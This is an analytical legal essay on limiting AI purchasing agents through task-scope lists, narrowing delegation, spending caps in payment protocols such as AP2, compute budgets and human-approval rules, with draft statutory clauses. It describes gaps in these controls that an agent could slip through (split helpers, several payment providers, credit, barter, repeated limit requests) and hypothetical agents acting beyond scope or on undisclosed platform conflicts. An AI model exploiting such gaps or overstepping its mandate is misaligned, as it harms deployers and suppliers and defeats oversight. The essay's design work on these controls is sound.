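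In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) describe the head of a company that sold through AI tools, who honoured the wrong prices his software had quoted. If a human salesperson had quoted them, a lawyer would probably call this ratification.

Desai and Riedl nevertheless oppose applying agency law directly to AI agents. They treat it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to software engineering for ways to do so. One is the API, an interface that lets one program request specified operations from another. A supplier's API might accept price requests and orders but offer no way to change the supplier's bank details. An agent that uses the API can't change them, whatever its instructions or incentives. Desai and Riedl consider such controls arguably stronger than the law's methods of disciplining a human agent.

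Kolt is more willing to use agency law to diagnose problems with AI agents, including whether one agent may delegate to another. But he doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work when an agent makes decisions that nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. Desai and Riedl reply that software can make AI agents easier to monitor than people.

Each side is right about a different part of the problem. An order system can check the supplier and part number on every order, which no manager could do for a human buyer. It can't determine whether the agent had a good reason to choose one permitted supplier over another. In an example from Riedl and Desai, an agent told to find an item for under $500 picks one at $450 over one at $425 because the platform has a deal with the seller of the $450 item. Both purchases are within the agent's task, but a human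 agent who made this choice for this reason would breach the duty of loyalty.

### Whose act is it when an agent uses a website?

A US appeals court considered this question in August 2026, in *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional Assistant that can shop on the user's instructions. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it did not permit Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity chose not to send the browser label that would have let Amazon see when an agent was in use.

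Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge barred the Assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*.

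The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on which computers communicated with each other, as WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains. The browser on the user's own computer fetches pages from Amazon. The Assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the court concluded that the user "accesses" Amazon with the Assistant's help.

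The Assistant could not count as the one gaining access either, because the statute covers access by a person. The court held that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute against liability. It worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution for shopping with an agent.

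The court was ruling on a temporary order, so it decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these two claims. It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs), or whether other evidence might show that Perplexity controlled the Assistant closely enough to have gained access itself.

The National Law Review suggests that a court might decide differently if a provider's servers contacted the website directly, or if an agent acted without a specific instruction from the user. Both could be true of the purchasing agent, which may run on the agent platform's servers and places orders for 90 days under one general instruction. The manufacturer and its platform should therefore be cautious about relying on this case.

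The court added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon has since relied on those terms. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Amazon blocked Meta's Muse with a message that unauthorised agents violate its Conditions of Use. Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December a judge rejected part of that complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

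The case shows that an agent may need permission from two parties for the same action. The manufacturer can authorise its agent to use a supplier's ordering site, but it can't consent on the supplier's behalf. If the supplier's terms forbid agents, the manufacturer may be in breach of contract even though the agent stayed within its mandate.

A statute that made every breach of a website's terms a breach of the agent's legal scope would go too far, because it would give every website owner a veto backed by public fines. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that even private barriers of this kind could expose people to liability for visiting sites without checking the terms, though he acknowledges that owners need some power to keep out hostile traffic. A statute on task scope could leave these disputes to contract law.

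### From a written scope to a permission

A computer can enforce a written scope in two main ways. Task scoping gives the system a description of the job, such as "keep the listed parts in stock", and has it judge whether each proposed action belongs to that job. Resource scoping lists the systems, records and operations the agent may use. The purchasing agent might be allowed to read stock records but not edit them, and to submit orders only for certain part numbers and to certain suppliers.

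A task description is closer to what the manufacturer means than a resource list is, but software has to interpret it, often using another AI model that may misread the description or accept a clever justification. With a resource list, the order system only has to look up the part number and the supplier, and it rejects the order if either is missing. But it would accept an order for five years' supply of a listed part as readily as an order for a week's supply.

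The manufacturer can combine the methods by having a person or an AI model translate the task into a resource list, which a person then checks. The law should apply to the finished list, because an inspector can test it with sample orders. To test an AI model's reading of "keep the listed parts in stock", an inspector would have to try many phrasings and could still miss one that causes a misreading.

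Permissions also have to survive delegation. Suppose the purchasing agent uses a second agent to collect quotes, which uses a third to read suppliers' websites. Call the set of actions open to each of them *P*<sub>1</sub>, *P*<sub>2</sub> and *P*<sub>3</sub>. Delegation is narrowing if each set is contained in the one before it:

*P*<sub>3</sub> ⊆ *P*<sub>2</sub> ⊆ *P*<sub>1</sub>

No agent in the chain receives a permission that the purchasing agent lacks, however long the chain becomes. The same is true of helpers working in parallel, because their combined permissions still lie inside *P*<sub>1</sub>. To enforce this, the order system can require a digitally signed record of each handover and reject any request that exceeds the permissions in any of those records. Agency law makes a human agent responsible for a subagent's excesses after they happen, whereas narrowing delegation prevents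 some of them.

The narrowing rule has gaps, though. Three helpers could each receive permission to spend $50,000, which respects the rule but allows $150,000 in total, so a spending control has to keep one running total for all of them. The purchasing agent could also ask for help from an agent that has its own permissions. If the factory's maintenance agent may hire contractors, the purchasing agent might get a storage shed built by asking that agent for one. Neither agent has given the other any permissions, so the narrowing rule doesn't apply. To block the request, the contracting system would have to check the permissions of both the agent that asked and the agent that acted.

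### A task-scope clause for the purchasing agent

An invented clause could put these points into law:

> 1. Before deploying a purchasing agent, the deployer shall list in its mandate: (a) each part the agent may order, by part number, with any permitted substitutes; (b) each legal entity from which it may order; (c) each kind of commitment it may make, and the maximum duration of each; and (d) each system it may use, and the operations it may carry out there.
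> 2. The deployer shall operate a control, which the agent cannot alter, that rejects any order or other operation outside these lists.
> 3. The deployer shall ensure that no agent to which the purchasing agent delegates work receives a permission that the purchasing agent lacks.
> 4. The deployer shall inform each listed supplier in writing which kinds of commitment the agent may make.
> 5. The deployer shall allow only a named person to change the lists, and shall keep a record of each change for two years.
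> 6. The market surveillance authority may inspect these lists and records, submit test orders, order the deployer to suspend the agent, and fine a deployer that breaches paragraphs 1 to 5.

Under paragraph 1(c), the manufacturer might enter "single purchase orders, for delivery within 60 days, with no exclusivity and no duty to buy again".

Suppose a supplier discontinues a listed bearing and offers one of the same size from another maker. A human buyer would probably have implied authority to accept it if a machine was about to stop and the change raised no safety concern. The control would reject the order unless the substitute was already on the list. The factory could lose a day's production while somebody updates it. The clause could instead permit "equivalent" parts, but then the agent would decide for itself which parts it was allowed to buy.

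Agency law and the clause lead to the same result for a new supplier. The approved list is an express limit, so a human buyer has no actual authority to buy from anyone else, however good the price. Paragraph 1(b) refers to legal entities because an entry for an online marketplace could otherwise let in thousands of sellers. An approved distributor could still buy parts from a maker that the manufacturer has rejected and resell them to the agent. The manufacturer could prevent this by listing approved makers as well as suppliers.

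The purchasing agent could sign a three-year exclusive contract for listed bearings with an approved supplier, with a first payment of $40,000. The parts, supplier and payment are all permitted, and the contract serves the agent's goal because it makes a shortage less likely. A human buyer would probably see that an instruction to restock shelves didn't cover a commitment of this size. The agent's 90-day term wouldn't limit the commitment either, because a contract can outlast the authority of whoever made it.

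Paragraph 1(c) blocks the contract because the order system would have no way to submit a three-year commitment. But the agent could still promise by email that the manufacturer would buy every bearing from this supplier until 2029. If the manufacturer had introduced the agent as its purchasing department, a court might find that the supplier reasonably relied on the promise. Paragraph 4 is meant to prevent this, since a supplier that has been told the agent can place only single orders would struggle to show that it reasonably believed otherwise.

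The clause doesn't change the agent's preference for a secure supply. The agent can't sign a three-year contract, but it could place a permitted 60-day order with the same supplier every month, and perhaps buy so much of the supplier's output that rival buyers can't get enough. An inspector who checked each order against the lists would find nothing wrong.

### When the task is "optimise procurement"

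The manufacturer has an incentive to write broad lists, because narrow ones cause delays. It might describe the task as "optimise procurement" and permit "industrial goods" from "any reputable supplier" under "any commercially reasonable agreement". Almost any order would satisfy these entries, so Section 2 of this clause would do little to limit the agent. Renting a second warehouse, signing the exclusive contract or buying a stake in a bearing maker could all plausibly count as optimising procurement.

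Agency law does little to confine an agent to its task, because implied authority covers acts incidental to the principal's objectives, and a broader objective makes more acts incidental. A human buyer would still recognise some unstated limits from experience and ask before buying a company. A deployer that relies on its AI agent to do the same gives up the main advantage of a written scope, which is that the limits don't depend on the agent's judgement.

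A duty of minimum specificity would make such lists harder to defend. It could read:

> Each entry shall be clear enough that two competent people who did not write the mandate, working separately, would agree on whether it permits a given action. No entry shall be wider than the recorded task reasonably requires. The recorded task shall state what the agent is to achieve, for which items, and how much is enough.

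An inspector could test the first sentence by giving two experienced buyers the same 50 proposed orders and comparing their answers. The buyers would probably disagree often about "any reputable supplier" and hardly ever about a list of 12 named companies. A regulator would have to choose a pass mark, such as agreement on 48 of the 50.

However, an entry can be clear and still too broad. "Any lawful purchase from anyone" would pass easily, because both buyers would approve nearly everything. The second sentence therefore requires the entries to be narrow. It is a standard in Kaplow's sense, so somebody has to judge what the task reasonably requires. Nobody can judge that if the task is "optimise procurement", so the third sentence calls for a specific task. If the task is "keep 30 days' supply of each part on the list", an inspector can reasonably ask why the agent needed permission to rent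 a warehouse.

The main objection is that people use agents to avoid listing everything in advance. Riedl and Desai consider it impractical, if not impossible, to list every acceptable behaviour in a complex setting. A general assistant that handles email, travel and research might need a new entry several times a day, and its user would soon approve new entries without reading them. That risk is a good reason to limit the duty to actions that commit money, create contracts or change other people's systems, and to exempt searching and drafting. Factory purchasing is an easier case, because most manufacturers already keep parts lists and approved-supplier lists for their human buyers.

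Even precise lists do not limit how much the purchasing agent can order. If it ordered 10,000 listed bearings from an approved supplier for delivery within 60 days, the order would pass every check in the task-scope clause.

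## Can spending caps and resource budgets be enforced?

A spending cap is probably the easiest of the five limits to enforce, because a payment system normally has the price before any money moves. A $50,000 cap would block an order for 10,000 bearings at $8 each, which costs $80,000, but would allow the same order at $4 each, which costs $40,000. The cap restricts the agent more than the manufacturer, which can raise the cap, open another account or run more agents.

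### One purchase, step by step

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a public set of technical rules for payments by agents. Google has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body whose payments group has chairs from Mastercard and Visa, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). Version 0.2 lets an agent pay while its user is away but is still a pre-release version, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*.

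Suppose the purchasing agent buys $4,200 of bearings by card. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase goes like this:

1. A buyer at the manufacturer signs an "open" mandate, which sets conditions for purchases the agent will make later. The screen where the buyer signs has to run on ordinary code, not an AI model.
2. The agent fills a cart, and the supplier returns a signed checkout with the items and the price.
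3. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for this one purchase of $4,200.
4. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, compares the closed mandate with the open one. If the amount, payee and date fit, it releases a payment token, which stands in for the card details. The card network, if it takes part, runs the same comparison.
5. The supplier checks a separate mandate that covers the items and the permitted sellers.
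6. The supplier's payment processor confirms that the payment token belongs to this checkout.
7. The bank that issued the card approves or declines the charge.

A spending cap can take effect at step 4, and the bank can apply the card's own credit limit at step 7. The supplier doesn't check the budget, so it can't tell how many orders the manufacturer has already placed that month.

None of these checks relies on the agent's honesty. AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in text that an agent reads. They therefore treat every agent as a possible attacker.

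### What a signed mandate can limit

The conditions in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* include a maximum for each payment, a total budget, a list of permitted payees and a range of payment dates. To apply the budget, the credential provider adds each new payment to all earlier payments under the same mandate and refuses the new payment if the sum exceeds the budget.

This budget covers the whole life of a mandate, so it doesn't quite fit the manufacturer's cap of $50,000 in any 30 consecutive days. The buyer could sign a new $50,000 mandate each month, but the agent could use up one mandate on its last day and the next one a day later, spending $100,000 in two days. AP2 lets others define new conditions, so an industry group could add a rolling budget. A payment company that didn't recognise the new condition would have to treat it as failed, which is the safer default.

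The budget also applies to each mandate rather than to the manufacturer as a whole, so two mandates with $5,000 budgets let a single agent spend $10,000. Even a single budget can be exceeded if two orders arrive together and the system checks both before recording either. With $10,000 remaining, it would approve two $8,000 orders, for a total of $16,000. AP2 forbids agents from submitting overlapping purchases under one mandate, but payment companies may choose whether to reject them.

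An expiry date is optional, although AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task. The documentation defines the maximum payment in cents, but an example beside the definition uses 100.50, which looks like dollars. A maximum of 50,000 could therefore mean $50,000 or $500, so a law that relied on these fields would have to specify the unit.

A mandate can list the exact quantity of each item in a checkout, which could have stopped the order for 10,000 bearings regardless of price. But AP2 doesn't yet let an agent spread that list over several checkouts, so a buyer would have to approve the quantities for each order. That would remove much of the reason for running a purchasing agent for 90 days.

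The agent can't change a mandate after the buyer signs it, but the manufacturer can sign a larger one at any time. In one of AP2's two trust models, the company that supplies the agent obtains the user's consent and then signs on their behalf, and the payment companies have to trust that it obtained consent.

These limits bind only the companies that adopt AP2. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping standard that can carry AP2 mandates, activates them only when both the seller and the platform declare support. AP2 also started with cards, and support for bank transfers was still listed as future work. A factory that pays most suppliers by invoice would need a similar check in its own order system.

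### Card schemes, single-use tokens and stablecoins

Mastercard and Google developed a related standard called Verifiable Intent. The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent* describes it as a tamper-resistant record that links a user's identity, what they authorised and what the agent did. Mastercard planned to build it into Agent Pay, its programme for purchases by agents. The record can later prove that an agent exceeded a $5,000 limit, but to prevent the overspending, someone must still check the payment against the record before it goes through.

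Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its requests to a merchant's website so that the merchant can distinguish it from an unknown bot. This identifies the agent but doesn't cap its spending, though a payment company could use the identity to apply a cap. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports that Visa, Mastercard and Ant International are working to make their agent protocols compatible.

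OpenAI and Stripe took a narrower approach in their Agentic Commerce Protocol. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes a single-use payment token with a maximum amount and an expiry time. The sample request in the protocol's *Delegate payment* page also ties the token to one merchant and one checkout. Adyen, a payment company that supports the protocol, requires all of these fields. According to an explainer from Eco, a vendor, the merchant's payment provider enforces the limits and the agent never receives the card number.

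These limits mainly prevent a merchant from overcharging or reusing the token. They don't cap total spending across purchases, because the token has no field for a running total. If the user approved twelve purchases of $5,000 each, the agent could spend $60,000 without exceeding the limit on any token. Support for other safeguards varies too. Worldpay, for example, doesn't offer 3DS, the check in which a bank asks the cardholder to confirm a payment, for purchases made this way.

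Agents can also pay with stablecoins, digital currencies designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The x402 protocol handles these payments over the web. A website replies to a request with a price and a payee, and the agent's wallet signs a payment of that amount to that payee, valid only for a short period. In the protocol's usual form, the stablecoin's program on the blockchain rejects any transfer that differs from what the wallet signed.

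This protects the payer from the website, but it doesn't protect the manufacturer from an agent that controls the wallet. The simplest cap is the wallet's balance. The manufacturer could put in $5,000 at a time and have a person refill it, but an automatic refill would defeat the cap. A mandate could add another limit, and AP2 includes sample code that combines the two.

| Method | Limit on amount | Limit on merchant | Expiry | Who rejects a payment outside the limits | Who can change the limits |
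|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandate | Each payment, and the total under one mandate | List of payees | Optional | Credential provider and card network | User, by signing a new mandate |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol token | One purchase | One merchant | Required | Merchant's payment provider | Platform, by requesting a new token for a purchase the user approves |
| x402 payment | Exact sum of one payment | One payee | Short period | The stablecoin's program | Whoever controls the wallet |

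### Computing, tool calls and time

An agent can also run up costs without buying anything. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) recounts an incident in which two research agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification. The team found out when it received a $47,000 bill for model use. If the cost built up evenly, a $5,000 limit would have stopped the agents on the second day.

Ye and Tan propose that every agent run under a "contract" that specifies its inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resources, duration, success criteria and conditions for termination. The resource part is a vector, which means a list of separate budgets. If *b<sub>i</sub>* is the budget for resource *i* and *c<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) is the amount used by time *t*, the agent must satisfy

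*c<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) ≤ *b<sub>i</sub>* for every *i*.

The manufacturer might allow its agent 2 million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), 500 tool calls and four hours of running time a day. The agent would have to stop after its 500th tool call, even if it had three hours left.

When an agent delegates work, its helpers share its budget. Ye and Tan call this a conservation law, meaning that the agents' total use of each resource can't exceed the original budget. They suggest holding back 10–15% as a reserve and dividing the rest among the helpers, for instance by task difficulty.

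Suppose the purchasing agent has $50,000, keeps $5,000 in reserve and divides the remaining $45,000 among three helpers in the ratio 3:2:1. They receive $22,500, $15,000 and $7,500. If the first helper finishes after spending $20,000, its unused $2,500 goes back to the reserve, which then holds $7,500. Together, the helpers can't spend more than $50,000, whereas in the earlier example each of the three had permission to spend that much.

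Ye and Tan tested contracts in four experiments. In the main experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another tested it. The agents worked on each problem twice, once with a contract and once without. The contract allowed them 50,000 tokens and up to three rounds of revision, and they received updates on what they had left. Without it, they had no token limit and up to six rounds. The contract reduced average use by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. That difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems may be too few to detect a loss of that size.

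The token cap can't have caused the saving by cutting agents off, because the reported variance under contract is too small for any of the 70 runs to have reached 50,000 tokens. The saving must have come from the lower limit on rounds, the updates about the budget, or both. The result is useful for a regulator because an inspector can count rounds easily, but it is weak evidence for a token cap.

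The second experiment had three agents research 50 topics in sequence. Ye and Tan report no violations of the conservation law, meaning that the budgets given to the three agents never added up to more than the total. But one agent used 56,000 tokens against a budget of 40,000 before the system stopped it. The system received a call's token count only after the call ended, so it could refuse the next call but couldn't interrupt the current one.

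Tight budgets can also make an agent worse at its task. In a test with 50 logic puzzles, the model solved 70% when it had 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, and 86% when it had 90 seconds and a moderate amount of reasoning. A very low computing cap might therefore lead the purchasing agent to place more mistaken orders. However, in the remaining experiment, which used 24 crisis-communication tasks, one agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted it.

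A spending limit on orders can be exact because the order system has the price before the purchase goes through. A limit on computing needs a margin because the exact usage of a call isn't known until it ends. If the largest possible call uses 10,000 tokens, the platform can guarantee a 40,000-token cap by refusing new calls once use passes 30,000. A token cap also covers only part of what an agent costs. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) lists tool calls, retries, security scans and reviewers' time among the other costs of coding agents.

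### Twenty agents and four payment providers

Suppose a law capped each purchasing agent at $5,000 a month. The manufacturer could divide its parts list among twenty agents, each complying with the law, and together they could spend $100,000 a month, twice what the manufacturer originally allowed its one agent.

A payment provider could add up all of a customer's agents and apply a second cap of $50,000 to the total. This works if all twenty agents use the same provider. If the manufacturer spreads them evenly over four, each provider handles five agents and at most $25,000, so none of them has a reason to block anything. In general, if provider *p* handles *n<sub>p</sub>* agents, the most the manufacturer's agents can spend is

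Σ<sub>*p*</sub> min(*n<sub>p</sub>* × $5,000, $50,000).

Twenty agents spread evenly over four providers can spend $100,000, and forty can spend $200,000. Adding more agents doesn't raise the total until the manufacturer opens an account with a fifth provider.

One solution is to divide the cap in advance, as in Ye and Tan's conservation law, so that each of the four providers enforces $12,500. The providers wouldn't need to exchange data during the month. But an agent that needed a $15,000 pump would be blocked even if no other agent had spent anything, and someone would have to make sure there were only four providers.

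The alternative is a running total that all the providers share. EMVCo, the body that manages the main specifications for card payments, released a draft framework for this in 2026. The draft says that cumulative budgets may require a shared record of what the user authorised, and proposes "Intent Services" through which payment companies could register and look up that record. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange this information today. The draft covers only cards, so the total would exclude payments by invoice or stablecoin.

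An aggregation rule applies a limit to the combined activity of all agents or accounts under common control. Whoever enforces it has to know which agents act for the same organisation, how much they have already committed and what they are about to commit. Suppliers know only about the orders they receive. The bank that issued a card can add up the charges on it, but may not be able to tell which ones an agent made. Anyone can add up the transfers from a wallet on a public blockchain, though often without knowing who owns the wallet.

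Payment protocols don't fully establish who owns an agent either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. It proposes a register that ties each agent to an identified legal person. This would help a regulator find all of the manufacturer's agents, but the regulator would still need payment data to add up their spending.

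The deployer should have to add up the spending, because it is usually the only party that can find out everything the total must include. It also has a motive to leave something out, so an authority could check the total afterwards against bank statements and suppliers' invoices, as tax inspectors do. This is slower than blocking payments as they are made, but it doesn't require every payment company in the world to join one system.

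### What a cap misses

A cap on payments misses purchases on credit. If a supplier gives the manufacturer 60 days to pay, the agent can order $200,000 of parts today and spend nothing this month. The cap should therefore count an order when the agent places it.

Barter may not appear in the payment records. The agent could swap surplus motors for bearings, or promise a supplier early access to the manufacturer's production plans in return for priority. The list of permitted commitments in the task-scope clause would help more here than a budget.

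Some services are free for the manufacturer but use other people's time or money. The agent could request quotes from 400 suppliers every morning, and their staff would have to read and answer the requests. A limit on tool calls or messages would reduce this burden, although the suppliers would probably prefer a limit on how often the agent may contact each of them.

An action's price is also a poor guide to its effects. Cancelling an order for a $90 seal may cost nothing but stop a production line worth far more. An email with false information about a rival buyer costs almost nothing to send but can do harm.

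Finally, an agent may earn money after it starts. If the purchasing agent can sell surplus parts, a cap on net spending lets it buy $50,000 of stock, sell it for $50,000 and start again. After ten rounds, it has placed $500,000 of orders with net spending of zero. A cap on the total value of orders prevents this, but limiting what the agent holds at any one time would need a separate cap.

### What a cap still achieves

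Despite these gaps, a spending cap gives a clearer guarantee than most other limits against failures that nobody anticipated. The manufacturer doesn't need to predict why its agent might overspend, whether through a planted instruction, an invented stock figure or a misreading of the task. If every order passes through the control, the loss from bad orders in any 30 days can't exceed $50,000.

A cap also creates records. Signed mandates and receipts can show what the buyer authorised and what the agent bought, and a refused order is an early sign that something is wrong. However, AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep this evidence, so a law would have to set a period.

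The main limitation of this reply is that the loss is usually the manufacturer's own, and the manufacturer already has a good reason to cap it without a law. The public has a stronger interest in limiting how much of a scarce part the agent can take from other buyers, or how much credit it can obtain from small suppliers. A $50,000 cap limits both to some extent, but $50,000 might still buy a small supplier's whole monthly output.

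### A budget clause for the purchasing agent

The following draft builds on the spending clause in the first section:

> 1. Before deploying a purchasing agent, the deployer shall record in its mandate: (a) the largest sum that all the deployer's purchasing agents together may commit in any 30 consecutive days; and (b) the largest number of model tokens, tool calls and hours of running time that they may together use in a day.
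> 2. An order counts towards the sum in paragraph 1(a) at its full price, including tax and delivery, when an agent places it, regardless of when or how the deployer pays. Refunds, credits and income from sales do not increase the remaining sum.
> 3. The deployer shall operate a single control, which no agent can alter, over every account and payment method that its purchasing agents can use. The control shall deduct each order from the remaining sum before sending it, and shall reject any order above that sum.
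> 4. Before each model call, the control shall set aside the most that the call could use, and shall refuse the call if the remaining allowance is smaller.
> 5. Only a named person with authority to commit the higher sum may raise a limit. The deployer shall record each change and its reason.
> 6. The deployer shall keep records of these limits, orders and changes for two years. The market surveillance authority may compare them with bank statements and invoices, submit test orders, order the deployer to suspend its agents, and fine a deployer that breaches paragraphs 1 to 5.

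The manufacturer would enter $50,000 under paragraph 1(a). Dividing the work among twenty agents would not raise this limit, because they would all draw on the same sum. The manufacturer could still try to create a subsidiary with its own cap, but a legislator could respond by counting companies under common control together, as some existing laws do.

An inspector could test paragraph 3 by having two agents each submit a $30,000 test order at the same moment, when neither has spent anything. The control should accept one and reject the other. If it accepts both, it is probably checking orders before recording them, or keeping a separate total for each agent.

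Under the rule on refunds, if a supplier takes back $8,000 of faulty bearings, the agent can't spend that $8,000 on replacements until the original order drops out of the 30-day window. The rule prevents an agent from repeatedly ordering and returning goods to tie up a supplier's stock, but it will sometimes inconvenience honest deployers. A buyer can place the replacement order by hand or raise the limit under paragraph 5.

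Paragraph 5 also covers the $60,000 emergency order that a fixed cap would block. A buyer with enough authority could approve it in a few minutes and record that a machine had failed. But an agent that prefers more stock to less has a reason to ask for a higher limit every week, and a busy buyer may eventually agree without checking whether the factory needs the parts.

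## Can the law fix how much an agent may do without human approval?

A law can specify which of the purchasing agent's orders need a person's approval, and an order system can hold those orders until the person replies. Making the person read them is much harder. In the largest experiment so far on approving an agent's commands, people let through more than 80% of the dangerous ones. A useful rule therefore has to limit requests to a small number and require tests of whether people notice the bad ones.

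### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role that remains for the user:

- Level 1, operator: the user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request.
- Level 2, collaborator: both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads, but asks the user for preferences and expertise.
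- Level 4, approver: the agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.
- Level 5, observer: the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

Feng and colleagues describe how one agent, with the same model and tools, would handle the same request at all five levels of autonomy. The request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research, and at level 5 it delivers a finished report. A developer can therefore choose to run a highly capable agent at a low level.

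They separate autonomy from agency, which depends largely on an agent's tools and resembles the action-space in Singapore's framework. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and little agency.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adds five levels of agency. The lowest covers agents that only reason about text they are given. Level 4 covers changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts, and level 5 covers changes that are hard to undo, including payments. The purchasing agent reaches level 5 whenever it pays a supplier, even if a buyer approved the payment, because approval determines who is responsible for a non-refundable order, not whether the order can be refunded.

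### Why "level 4 agents" is a poor legal category

Suppose a law allowed purchasing agents to operate at level 4 but not level 5. The manufacturer's agent reorders familiar bearings without asking anyone, which looks like level 5. It waits for approval before buying a new part, which is level 4, and it might ask a buyer to choose between two substitutes, which is level 3. Safin and Balta note that a fixed checkpoint moves a system towards level 4 only at that step. If one checkpoint were enough to classify the whole system as level 4, the manufacturer could comply by requiring approval for orders above $1 million, which its agent never places.

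Level numbers also mean different things in different schemes. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) counts from 0 to 4, so level 4 is its highest. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces an older scheme with "consultant" at level 2 and "collaborator" at level 3. Feng and colleagues have these two in the opposite order because their scheme names the user's role, while the older one names the AI's.

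A statute could define its own levels of autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts Feng and colleagues' scheme, cites the levels of driving automation as proof that such scales can be used in regulation. But driving is one kind of task, whereas the purchasing agent reads stock records, negotiates and pays, and each of these may need a different amount of supervision.

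Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. To find that level, a tester first gives the agent tasks to do alone. If the agent misses a set success rate, the tester adds human approval, then human advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. The result depends on the tasks, since an agent that can reorder a bearing alone may need a lot of help with a supply contract. The certificate lapses when the agent's tools or environment change, so connecting the agent to a new supplier's website could require a new certificate.

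Another problem for drafters is that the "user" in this scheme can be another AI agent. A manufacturer could have a second agent approve the first one's orders and still describe the system as level 4. A law meant to require human approval therefore has to specify that the approver is a human. Drafters can avoid the classification problem by requiring approval for particular actions, such as the first order of a new part.

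### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would let the consumer set an agent's level of autonomy. It has no legal force yet. The European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions on it (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026), and they may change the text. The rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force. A law firm writing before the text came out did not expect that to happen before the end of 2028 (Legal 500, *Inside The EU's Planned Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

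Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can take actions and make decisions with legal effects for its user, including concluding contracts, without human intervention. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says the definition includes AI systems under human oversight. According to the Czech trade magazine CIOtrends, the rules cover a system even if its user approves every purchase, and the law firm Bristows thinks they may also cover simple shopping tools with fixed rules. The definition depends on what the software can do, so a provider couldn't avoid it by adding an approval button.

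Article 26 covers traders that offer such systems to consumers. When a consumer first uses the system, the trader must have them choose one of three settings:

- the consumer confirms every contract;
- the consumer confirms only certain contracts, using criteria they set, such as a maximum price or a time limit;
- the consumer confirms nothing, and the agent concludes contracts alone.

The consumer can change the setting at any time. Before asking for confirmation, the agent must show key information, including the price and the seller's identity.

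The third setting is full autonomy, so the proposal doesn't cap what a consumer's agent may do alone. It also lets the consumer choose the maximum price in the second setting. But it requires an express choice, so a provider couldn't treat silence as consent to full autonomy. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that traders may not use contract terms or interface design to undermine these duties. That rule might also cover a provider that nagged its customers until they gave up the right to confirm purchases.

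Under Article 26(4)(b), if the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and obtain the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer has chosen full autonomy. The agent in Riedl and Desai's example, which favoured a seller that had a deal with its platform, would have to disclose the deal and wait for the consumer's answer. William Fry describes the effect as "making autonomy the privilege of the unconflicted". Such payments and conflicts are a good trigger for mandatory approval because an inspector can look for them in the provider's contracts and accounts, without studying how the agent made its choice.

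The wording leaves some doubt about which deals count. Bristows asks whether a commission the provider receives only after a completed sale is a payment "for proposing" the contract. William Fry asks whether a retailer's own assistant always has a conflict when it proposes the retailer's products. If it does, the assistant could never buy from that retailer without confirmation.

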